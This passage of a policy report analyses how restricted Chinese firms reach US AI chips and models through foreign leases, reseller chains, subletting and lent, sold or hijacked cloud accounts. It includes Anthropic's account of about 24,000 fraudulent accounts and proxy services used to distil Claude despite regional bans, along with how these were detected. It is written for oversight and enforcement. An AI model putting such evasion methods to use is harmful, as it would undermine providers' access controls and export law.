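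On the day of the payment, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, describe this agreement and report that Apex's registered address is Lazada One, a building that Alibaba and its online shopping unit lease together. The ownership structure put some distance between Alibaba and Megaspeed, but a provider that looked up its customer's address and parent company would have been unlikely to miss the link.

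In May 2026, Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so its report deserves some suspicion. The corporate records support the financial link but do not show that it was illegal.

Reuters published much more detail on 1 December 2026, after reviewing Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts their total value at US$13.3 billion; the figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars. The total includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, according to Reuters' companion list of the largest entries, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not a revenue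 figure.

Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, although AsiaOne describes the second amount as an order. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules with GB300s, a later Blackwell product, from the Californian manufacturer Aivres for $804 million. That is about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the additional components it bought for them. The systems may not be the same model, but Apex's deposits look large enough to cover most or all of the hardware's cost, which is considerably more than a customer would need to put down just to show it was serious.

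Some of the quantities also match. One agreement with Apex, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of servers with H200 chips. A supplementary agreement, listed at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, which is the 16-bit speed Nvidia specifies for a GB300 rack of 72 chips, so the agreement very likely covers those modules. Megaspeed seems to have ordered particular machines for Alibaba, rather than building a general stock and then looking for customers.

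If so, the 249 racks alone would contain 17,928 chips. A chip that works at several bit lengths is counted at its highest TPP. Nvidia lists the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60,000 TPP. Together the chips would provide about 1.08 billion TPP, roughly 90 times the November 2026 threshold.

The evidence of what happened after the companies made these agreements is weaker. Reuters could not establish which transactions the parties completed, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have needed. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, or whether Chinese firms logged in remotely. Monthly service agreements of $14 million to $16 million in late 2024 suggest that Apex was receiving computing power by then, since a customer would have little reason to agree to monthly service from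 machines that did not exist.

The records also show how far an end user can be from a data centre's landlord. Megaspeed agreed to take 96 megawatts of data centre capacity from YTL DC South in Malaysia for seven years. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries had about $300 million of cloud-services agreements with each other, and Apex was a customer of the group. If Alibaba's engineers ran work in that building, four or five contracts could have separated them from the landlord, and each contract could have been genuine.

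Whether any of this was illegal depends on exactly what Megaspeed did. Renting chips to an Alibaba subsidiary was generally lawful before 19 November 2026. It is less clear that buying the chips was lawful, because an older rule required a licence for chips destined for companies with a Chinese parent. The deposits and matching quantities make it easier for BIS to argue that these chips were destined for Alibaba. Sending the chips themselves to China without a licence would be the clearest violation, but the public records do not show that this happened.

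*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List. According to Stanciuc's paraphrase, it cited a significant risk that they "were or could become" involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. This is a lower standard than finding that they had done so, and Bloomberg could not determine which specific findings led to Apex's listing.

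Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba said Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and that it would challenge the listing. In that statement, Alibaba did not deny renting. Nvidia said it was cooperating with congressional investigations and did not plan to sell to Aivres. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023.

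According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba and that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless". The laboratory is Zhejiang Lab, the institute that had considered buying time on AWS in 2024. If Megaspeed's chips had supported military work, BIS's older restrictions on helping foreign military intelligence might have applied even to a rental. But Alibaba's part in founding the lab is not evidence that the lab ever used those chips.

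### How good is the evidence?

Tan calls the evidence that Chinese companies lease US chips in third countries solid. Tan thinks they probably also rent from data centres inside the United States, but this is much less well documented. Tan believes they most likely prefer third countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. US surveillance law also lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. That should make a Chinese company wary of AWS in Singapore as well as AWS in Virginia, so the provider's nationality may matter as much as where the machines are.

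The difference may also arise because some arrangements are easier for journalists to detect. Building a data centre in Malaysia produces customs entries, security pledges and large deposits that they can find, whereas renting existing machines in Virginia produces a billing record that only the provider and perhaps a reseller can see. The lack of public cases in the United States is therefore weak evidence that few exist. Tan counts all 11 Chinese entities as using third countries, but the tender review does not establish where the machines were. Shenzhen University's AWS account, for example, could have given it access to servers in several countries, including the United States.

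In May, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent inside the United States instead. The November rule probably has that effect, so the gap matters more now than it did then.

| Case | Kind of arrangement | Evidence | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Resale, unless Yunda lent its own account | Good for the purchase, none for what the university ran | Lawful; a breach of AWS's terms if Yunda had no permission |
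| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Purchase of an overseas account | Good for the purchase, none for its use | No reported breach of export law; against Anthropic's terms if staff used Claude from China |
| Suzhou Institute | Rental through a Chinese supplier | Fair; the provider and location are unknown | Rental lawful; how the chips were obtained is unknown |
| INF Tech and Tencent | Leasing in Indonesia and Japan | Good, but from press reports | Lawful |
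| Alibaba through Apex and Megaspeed | Leasing through a subsidiary | Strong for contracts and payments, weaker for use | Rental generally lawful; purchase of the chips open to dispute; diversion alleged |
| Moonshot in Thailand | Unknown | Weak | Illegal acquisition alleged; remote use alone lawful |

Shenzhen University's purchase is the best public example of resale on a large US cloud, and it was small. None of these cases shows a restricted Chinese firm using a lent or hijacked account. The "overseas AWS account" bought to reach Claude comes closest, but a supplier could equally have opened it in the centre's own name.

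This absence isn't very reassuring, because neither party to a lent account has any reason to publish a tender or file a security pledge. On the other hand, a Chinese company that could openly lease thousands of Blackwell chips in Indonesia had little reason to borrow a stranger's account to use 64 older ones. Cases from before November 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what companies will do once the large leases need a licence.

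## How does computing power pass through resellers?

A Chinese company that now needs a licence to lease thousands of chips in Malaysia could try to rent smaller amounts of computing power from resellers. These are easy to find, since AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell through partners, who may also provide support, send the bills or build the customer's system. How much the cloud provider learns about the end user depends largely on whose name is on the account.

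### Resale that the provider has arranged

AWS has two resale models, set out in its terms for partners that buy through an authorised distributor (AWS, 2021). Under the end customer account model, the customer has its own AWS account and accepts AWS's customer agreement, but the reseller sets the price. Under the distributor account model, the distributor owns the account, and the customer has a contract only with the reseller. The table combines those terms with AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024).

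| | End customer account | Distributor account |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms govern the customer's use | AWS's | The reseller's |
| Company name on the account | The customer's | The distributor's |
| Who holds the top-level login | The customer | The distributor, which can pass it on after giving AWS 30 days' notice |
| Who gets AWS's bill | The distributor | The distributor |
| How AWS learns who the customer is | From the account and a monthly report | From a monthly report |

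For each account, the distributor's monthly report lists the customer's company name, email domain, city, country and postcode, and the firm that made the sale. AWS can screen those names against the Entity List. But the required fields do not include owners or parent companies, so the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would appear as a German customer. The programme terms also don't require the reseller to check identity documents, though the reseller's separate agreement with AWS may.

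AWS describes almost the same choice for partners that buy from it directly. If the partner owns the accounts, the email addresses on them should also be the partner's, so any question from AWS goes to the partner first. Under one type of support contract, the reseller must also keep its customers from contacting AWS for help, and can lose the contract if too many of them do. This is sensible customer service, but it removes one of the few occasions when AWS might talk to the people using the machines. If Shenzhen University had bought its account under these programmes, AWS could have had the university's name on the account itself or only in a distributor's report.

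Resellers may know little about how their customers use the computing power they buy. Cloudvisor, an AWS reseller, receives the information it needs for invoices but has no access to its customers' workloads or data. But AWS offers a setting that gives the distributor full control over what a customer's accounts can do, and possibly access to the customer's content.

Who pays for a cloud account is becoming a less reliable sign of who controls it. Since November 2025, AWS has let partners take over a customer's bill while the customer keeps full control of its management account (AWS, 2025). The customer sees its costs at rates the partner sets. A company whose bills go to an unrelated business may therefore be an ordinary customer of an authorised reseller.

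Microsoft's programme can have more layers, but Microsoft has a contract with everyone in them. To buy from Microsoft directly, a partner must pass business vetting and have at least 12 months' experience as a smaller reseller and $1 million in programme revenue, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements*. Smaller resellers buy from a distributor and have no direct billing relationship with Microsoft, but they must accept Microsoft's partner agreement before they can trade with the distributor. Customers must accept Microsoft's customer agreement before a partner can place an order for them, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider (CSP) program guide, agreements, price lists, and offers*.

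Microsoft tells its reseller partners that they "own the relationship end to end" in day-to-day dealings with customers. Microsoft's *An introduction to CSP* (2021) says they also have complete discretion over prices and payment terms. A customer's willingness to pay double the market rate might be a warning sign, but the reseller may be the only company that sees it.

Until March 2025, a reseller setting up a customer's billing subaccount with Google had to give only the customer's company name and web domain. Under the current rules in Google's *Add a customer*, the reseller must also supply a contact at the customer and attest that the information is accurate. It may not enter placeholders or its own details. The contact requirement does not apply to customers exempt from accepting Google's terms directly, such as public bodies. Google collects the information partly to meet regulatory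 requirements, and a reseller that supplies false details breaches its agreement with Google.

However, a reseller can attest for 200 customers at once, which does little to encourage it to check each one again. If a customer later changes its details in its own Google console, the reseller's copy does not update automatically, so Google depends on someone telling the reseller.

### Subletting, marketplaces and clouds that rent from clouds

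A lot of computing power also changes hands outside these programmes. A company that reserves GPUs for a year usually pays less per hour than one that rents them by the day, but it also pays for hours when they sit idle. If its reservation runs from January to December and its project finishes at the end of May, it can use the remaining seven months for other work, sublet them or leave the GPUs idle.

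GPU marketplaces help such companies find buyers. On a marketplace like Vast.ai, suppliers list machines and strangers rent them, often by the hour. The marketplace takes the payment and gives the buyer a login, so the supplier may never learn the buyer's name. The supplier may be renting the machine from a cloud provider, and the marketplace would not know unless it asked.

Whether a cloud provider can identify the buyer depends on how the computing power is resold. AWS has long let customers sell the remaining months of some reservations to other AWS customers. The buyer needs its own AWS account, so AWS knows who both parties are. If the seller instead gives buyers logins to machines on its own account, AWS sees only the seller.

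Some cloud companies also rent from each other. A small cloud may lease whole servers from a large one, divide them with its own software and sell them under its own brand. Large clouds also rent when they run short of capacity. Microsoft, for example, has rented a great deal of GPU capacity from CoreWeave, a much smaller company. The owner expects the tenant to have its own customers, and a wholesale contract normally allows this, unlike the ordinary AWS customer agreement.

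### Three sales between a data centre and Shenzhen

Suppose a large provider leases 1,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre to a Dutch cloud company for a year, and the contract allows subletting. The Dutch company sublets 400 of the chips to a consultancy in Warsaw and 400 to another in Dubai, both on monthly terms. Both consultancies rent their chips to the same AI developer in Shenzhen, which gives it access to 800 H100s, enough to exceed BIS's threshold.

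The provider checked the Dutch company properly and knows who owns it, who pays the bill and how many chips are in use. But the Dutch company's customers log in through that company's own system, so the provider has no list of them, and its records show only one European customer with 1,000 chips in heavy use.

The Dutch company knows both consultancies and can see which machines each one uses. It can probably also see the internet addresses of the people who connect, unless they go through the consultancies' own servers. It does not know the developer's name, because its customers are the consultancies and the subletting contract does not require them to name their own customers.

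Each consultancy knows that its client is in Shenzhen and that 400 H100s are well below the threshold. The Warsaw firm has never heard of the Dubai firm, so neither has an obvious reason to think that the developer has exceeded the threshold.

Nobody in this chain has lied, and the provider could truthfully say that it knew of no Chinese user. BIS's rule covers indirect access, but it depends on knowledge, and different companies hold the relevant facts. The consultancies know the user's name, and the Dutch company could add up the chips if it also knew the name.

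Short sublets make users harder to track. The Dutch company's contract with the provider runs for a year, but it sublets the machines for a month at a time. If the provider asks the company once a year who is using the machines, an answer that covers only current users could leave out 11 earlier groups of tenants.

### Getting the names back up the chain

The most direct remedy is for each seller to report its customers to the seller above it. If both consultancies named the developer and the Dutch company passed the names on, the provider could add the two 400s to get the developer's total. The reports would need a company registration number as well as a name, since one consultancy might write the developer's name in Chinese and the other might use an English brand. They would also need the number of chips and the dates. The customer details in AWS's monthly report and Google's attestation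 include neither. AWS and Google can get usage from their own billing records when each customer has a separate account, but the provider in Norway cannot.

BIS's 2024 proposal would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers identified customers. Without that rule, the duty to report depends largely on contracts. Providers can require each reseller to impose the same terms on the next one, as Microsoft does through its partner agreement. The reseller contract of rhipe, a distributor of Microsoft services, has a category called "Vendor Terms" for conditions that Microsoft imposes. AWS's 2021 terms likewise bar customers on distributor accounts from selling or transferring logins, and make the reseller responsible for enforcing the ban.

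Such a clause gives the provider grounds to cut off a reseller that breaks it, but doesn't help the provider detect the breach. If the Dubai consultancy promises to have no Chinese clients and then takes one, the provider has the consultancy's promise but not the client's name.

To check a reseller's customer details, the provider needs the right to see its contracts, invoices and bank receipts, and to contact some of its customers. Random checks of a few customers can easily miss false details. Suppose a reseller has 200 customers, two of them with false details, and an auditor examines 20 at random. Even an auditor who recognises every false entry has only a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. It would be better to start with the customers that use the most chips, because the law is concerned with large volumes. A buyer of 400 H100s would be among most resellers' largest customers.

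Separate accounts for each customer make audits easier and let the provider act against a single customer. A Google reseller can suspend one customer's subaccount, for example for not paying, and Google occasionally suspends subaccounts itself over possible breaches of its terms. If a reseller puts 50 customers on one account, closing it to stop one customer also cuts off the other 49, so the provider may well hesitate. But separate accounts identify only the reseller's direct customers, not anyone those customers sublet to. They also don't suit a tenant like the Dutch company, whose whole business is running its own account system on leased machines.

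AWS has already set stricter terms for firms that resell sensitive services. Its 2021 terms required firms reselling Ground Station, which lets customers communicate with satellites, to ensure that those customers held the right licences and to give AWS the licensing information. Firms reselling GameLift, which hosts online games, had to meet AWS at least once a year to review their compliance. Similar requirements for firms that resell hundreds of advanced GPUs would be a small extension of these terms.

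### Nvidia's 49 percent

A supplier can also cap how much of a cloud's business comes from a particular country. Nvidia reportedly did this shortly before the November rule. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account, based on five people familiar with the matter, that clouds buying Nvidia chips must sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The condition applies only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

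Because the rule is unwritten, people can disagree about what it measures. Stan's first report refers to "services". Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold. According to a later account of the same policy, Nvidia refuses customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. These measures can give different results. For example, if a cloud with 10,000 B200s rents 4,500 to Chinese companies at $4 an hour and the other 5,500 elsewhere at $3, Chinese companies rent 45 percent of the chips but provide 52 percent of the revenue.

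One advantage of capping revenue share is that an accountant can check it against invoices and bank receipts without looking at anyone's code or data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators must now track the Chinese share of their business, which means asking where customers come from. The cap also makes it difficult to build a cloud company around one Chinese tenant, as Megaspeed may have done for Alibaba. Nvidia may have had such cases in mind, but it has not explained its reasons.

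The share of a cloud's revenue that comes directly from Chinese customers is a poor guide to who runs the work. A cloud that earns $100 million a year, $60 million of it from Chinese companies, is well over the cap. If a Singapore reseller takes over $15 million of those contracts and rents the same chips to the same Chinese companies, the cloud's accounts show a Chinese share of 45 percent, and every invoice is genuine. A cap based on direct customers can therefore push Chinese business into longer chains of resellers, where it is harder to see. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to count revenue by end user, and the cloud would need its resellers' customer lists.

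A percentage is also a poor measure of computing power. The cloud with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, if Nvidia counts chips. Those chips total 176.4 million TPP, nearly 15 times BIS's threshold, so outside the United States the rental would now normally need a licence. A cloud with only 300 B200s could rent them all to one Chinese company without needing a licence under that provision, but it would fail Nvidia's test.

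Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have since gone further and won't supply GPUs if any of the resulting capacity will go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report of 26 November relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). CNBC cited two people, so this is weaker evidence than the report on Nvidia's cap, and it doesn't show how many sellers have adopted the condition.

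A complete ban on Chinese customers, direct or indirect, avoids arguments about percentages but is even harder to verify. A single server sublet to a Chinese customer would violate it, and a cloud provider cannot honestly promise that none of its customers' customers is Chinese unless it knows who they all are. I expect many providers to limit their promises to what they know about their direct customers. The chip seller's main sanction is to refuse the next order, which matters a lot to a growing provider but much less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

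 The ban also covers rentals that are perfectly legal, such as a handful of GPUs for a Chinese online shop.

Stan reports that thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7 percent in a month. A cloud operator with idle machines and loans to repay has less reason to scrutinise a new reseller.

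### What resellers stand to lose

Resellers have good reasons to dislike handing over their customer lists. The lists are among their most valuable assets, and the provider asking for them is often a competitor. AWS, for example, sells directly to the same kinds of customers as its partners do. In the Norwegian example, the provider could use the Dutch company's report to offer both consultancies a lower price. Contracts can forbid this, but the Dutch company would have trouble proving that a salesperson had seen the list.

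An independent auditor could hold the customers' names instead. The auditor would match customers across resellers, look up their parent companies and tell the provider only about those that needed a licence or broke the provider's terms. In the example, the auditor would need lists from both consultancies, and someone would have to pay for the work.

Checking customers costs small firms proportionately more. If each customer takes two hours a year, a reseller with 200 customers spends 400 hours on checks, or ten weeks of one person's time. That is a serious expense for a company with eight employees, though only a nuisance for one with 500. Lost sales may cost even more. Udinmwen quotes one reaction to Nvidia's cap: "It will definitely hurt business".

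BIS will have no interest in most of the customers on these lists. A provider could spare small resellers much of the work by asking for names only when a buyer gets more than, say, 50 H100s. A developer that stayed within that limit would need at least 16 separate purchases in the same data centre to exceed BIS's threshold. But the provider would not learn about a sale like the Singapore firm's 48 GPUs.

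## What is known about lent, sold and hijacked accounts?

A reseller usually has contracts and invoices that an auditor can ask for, but an engineer who gives a friend the firm's login may leave no record except a text message. There is no published case of a Chinese organisation reaching restricted chips through a lent, sold or hijacked account. The nearest evidence comes from people who cheated cloud providers to mine cryptocurrency, intruders who started GPU machines with stolen logins, and Chinese AI developers accused of using thousands of false accounts to reach Anthropic's Claude models.

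### Two frauds that lasted for months

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running calculations. Computing is their main cost, so mining is very profitable for anyone who can avoid paying for the computers.

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained the personal details of 70 people in 2017 in return for forging driving licences. They included Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. The Star (2022) reports that Ho took control of Merrill's American Express account and then opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. Between November 2017 and January 2018 he used the card at least 40 times to buy about $5.2 million of computing from AWS. He bought about $250,000 more from Google. Ho had hijacked a card account, but the cloud accounts were new. A signup check that compared the customer's name with the name on the card would probably have found a match.

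Ho also tricked the providers into giving his accounts more privileges, more processing power and later payment dates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. For a short time he was one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. AWS kept serving him after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid. It suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails to "Merrill" failed to get him to pay, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024).

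The real Merrill's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, but he later got the money back. Ho tried again with AWS under another man's name but obtained only $21 of computing. AWS may have become better at recognising him, though the published accounts don't explain the difference. A Singapore court sentenced Ho to ten years in prison in 2022 for these and other offences.

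Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He registered accounts under various names and through companies he ran, including MultiMillionaire LLC. The indictment put the loss at more than $2.5 million for one provider and more than $969,000 for the other.

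The providers asked Parks about his questionable data usage and growing debts, but he deflected their questions. He told one of them that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, though neither the company nor the students existed. Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, adds that Parks had five accounts at one provider and persuaded it to defer his bills. The provider twice suspended an account for nonpayment and fraud, and each time Parks was using another within a day. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

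Both men had to ask for higher limits, which gave the providers a chance to question them before the losses grew. Someone who borrows an established firm's account may never have to ask, because the firm already has higher limits. The Singapore firm, for instance, can run 64 GPUs.

Both frauds seem to have ended mainly because of unpaid bills. Restricted users may have plenty of money and good reason to pay on time, so they would be harder to find this way. Parks's story about the students is probably more informative, because a provider can ask the right question at the right moment and still accept a false answer, particularly if it cannot check whether the customer's business exists.

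### Stolen logins and GPU machines

In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, intruders had mining software running within ten minutes of getting into an account, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*. They tried to start large groups of machines, some with GPUs, and kept adding more until they reached the limits on the victims' accounts.

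AWS's security engineers discovered the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. The intruders also logged in from unusual networks and places and ran commands that were unusual for those accounts. AWS says it alerted the customers quickly, but not how long this took or how much the intrusions cost them. The post also promotes the AWS security service that flagged the activity, so it is not neutral evidence of how many such intrusions AWS catches.

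Some of the evidence in that campaign was specific to mining. Miners connect to known mining services, which a provider can list, but a developer training a model has no reason to contact them. The unusual location and the sudden burst of new machines would be more useful for detecting a restricted user.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion later that month in which the intruder also tried to use AI chips. The intruder found a login that an AWS customer had left in public storage and had full control of the account within minutes. The intruder first ran AI models, including several versions of Claude, and then tried five times to start one of AWS's more powerful GPU machines, but AWS had none available. The intruder then started an older machine with eight A100s, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes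 for reasons that remain unclear.

Brucato and Clark, who work for the security company Sysdig, think the intruder may have wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. A script left in the cloud account was written for training. Comments in the code were in Serbian, and nothing in the description of the attack suggests a link to China. But the attack does show that thieves have begun to look for the machines a restricted user would want, and that a stolen login doesn't guarantee getting them. When the best GPUs are scarce, a thief may find only older ones available at short notice. A thief might get newer GPUs by hijacking the account of a customer who has already reserved them, but that customer would be more likely to notice.

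Intruders can get into cloud accounts through software flaws as well as stolen or weak passwords. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributed 47.1 percent of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials. A 2026 edition reported that intruders were now more often exploiting flaws in third-party software that customers had installed. Neither finding is specific to GPU theft. But an intruder who enters through such a flaw may be able to run work on machines the customer is already renting, without causing a strange login or a higher bill. The customer might notice only that its own programs were running more slowly.

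### Anthropic's networks of false accounts

The largest published investigation of restricted users on other people's accounts concerns access to a model. Anthropic bars customers in China and Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad from using Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this ban. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

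According to Anthropic, the developers' aim was distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these developers to use Claude at all. None of the three had publicly answered the accusation when TechInformed reported it. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the developers and used the same post to argue for export controls. It did, however, give a fair amount of detail about its reasons.

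Much of the access came through proxy services, companies that resell Claude without permission. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service replaced it. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so many of the accounts may have looked normal individually.

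Anthropic found the networks by matching IP addresses and request metadata across accounts, and other companies had seen some of the same users on their own platforms. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from some of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

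The later figures are larger but harder to reconcile. *앤트로픽 "中 알리바바, 허위계정 동원해 클로드 접근 시도"* (안, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that Anthropic had written to US senators and White House officials about Alibaba. The letter alleged that Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts since April. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figures for Alibaba as more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts.

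The periods overlap, yet the June count of accounts is about seven times the September count. Anthropic may have used different criteria, for example counting every account it linked to Alibaba in June but only the most active ones in September. If the September figures are complete, each account averaged about 470 exchanges a day for three months, much heavier use than in the earlier campaigns.

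WDEZ reported that Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs in all, including Xiaomi. US agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on the practice.

There is clearly a market for this kind of access. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that hide Chinese users' identities from US AI companies. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

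The comparison with rented chips is limited because Anthropic runs the model itself and can examine the requests, whereas an IaaS provider typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A cloud provider could still use payment details, internet addresses and the times when machines are busy to look for some of the same links between accounts. The legal position also differs, because Anthropic described the access as a breach of its terms and regional restrictions, which is not the same as a breach of export law.

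Requests to a model are also much easier to split across accounts than a training run. A proxy service can send each request through a different account because Claude can answer each one separately, but chips that are training a large model together have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. A developer who borrowed eight GPUs from each of 100 strangers could not easily use the 800 GPUs as one cluster. They would be more useful for work that divides well, such as small experiments or running a finished model. A restricted user who wants to train a large model therefore has more reason to look for a few big accounts than for thousands of small ones.

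### The victim complains and the lender pays

Someone who steals the Singapore firm's account may run the same work on its GPUs as someone who borrows it. The provider's chances of finding out depend heavily on what the firm does next.

| What happens | If a thief has the login | If the firm has lent the login |
|---|---|---|
| The bill rises | The firm disputes it, once somebody notices | The firm pays, using the borrower's money |
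| The provider asks about new activity | The firm doesn't recognise it | The firm has an explanation ready |
| The provider asks for the director's passport again | The director shows it and learns that something is wrong | The director shows it |
| The provider resets the login | The thief probably loses access | The firm passes on the new login |

Repeating an identity check can therefore help when an account has been stolen, mainly because it puts the provider in touch with the real customer. The check is less useful if the customer lent the account willingly, because it only confirms the customer's identity, which the provider already knew.

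Paying the bill is some evidence that an account holder consented to the use, though a careless finance department could also explain it. Merrill's finance staff paid for computing that Ho had used, and a large company with a large cloud bill could make the same mistake for months. A lender who gets caught can also claim to be a victim, but the provider would then want to know why the firm had paid every bill for half a year without asking what it was for.

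Thieves have good reason to hurry because they expect to lose the account. Suppose a thief starts 20 extra machines, each with eight A100s, on the Singapore firm's account on a Friday evening, and the firm's engineer shuts them down 60 hours later. At the price in Brucato and Clark's case, the firm would owe about $39,000, and the thief would have had 9,600 GPU-hours. If the firm instead lends out 48 of its existing GPUs for a year, the borrower gets 420,480 GPU-hours, which is almost 44 times as much and about 15 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The firm's bill need not rise, because it was already paying for those machines.

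Even a much bigger theft would be small by export-control standards. At $32.77 an hour for eight A100s, Ho's $5.2 million would pay for about 575 of the chips running constantly for three months. Together, those chips total about 2.9 million TPP, roughly a quarter of BIS's threshold. Ho had to persuade AWS to raise his limits and defer his bills before he could use that much computing. A hijacked account could suit a short job, but it looks like a poor way to train a large model.

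One weakness of lending is that the two sides have to trust each other. If the borrower trains a valuable model on the firm's account, whoever holds the top-level login can probably copy or delete it. The firm could also take the money and change the password. Even someone who buys the login outright runs the risk that the original holder will prove their identity to the provider and ask for the account back. The borrower can't easily sue over any of this, since the arrangement broke the provider's terms. People who already know each other, or who work for related companies, face less risk.

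### Colleagues, universities and affiliates

Friends and colleagues may also lend accounts without thinking of it as lending, since research groups often share equipment and logins are easy to share. There is very little published evidence about how often this happens with cloud GPUs. The closest is a remark by Anthropic that the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, all of which it now checks more strictly. But that remark concerns accounts set up on false pretences, rather than legitimate accounts whose holders share a password.

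Suppose a professor in Singapore rents eight GPUs from AWS for a joint paper and gives the login to a co-author at a university in Shenzhen. While the co-author runs the experiments they planned together, she is arguably working on the professor's behalf, which the AWS agreement allows. If she then uses the GPUs for a project of her own, the agreement probably no longer allows it. The user, machines and address are the same in both cases, so AWS may be unable to tell the difference, and the professor might not notice either.

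Export law would probably permit both uses of so few GPUs, unless the co-author's university were under US sanctions or the professor knew the work was for a foreign military intelligence service.

Companies have a similar problem with their affiliates. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had been using Anthropic's programming tool without authorisation (The News International, *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI*, 2026). Some allegedly gained access through overseas subsidiaries and through other companies' clouds, such as Microsoft's (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*). An engineer at such a subsidiary might have a genuine work address in Singapore and use an account that belongs to the employer, but the use would still be a breach because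 of who owns the employer.

A firm's ownership can also change without anyone lending or selling a login. If a Shenzhen company buys the Singapore firm, the same engineers can keep using the same 64 GPUs for the same shipping documents. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm would immediately lose access to Claude because its new parent is Chinese, but its 64 GPUs would still be too few on their own to need a licence from BIS.

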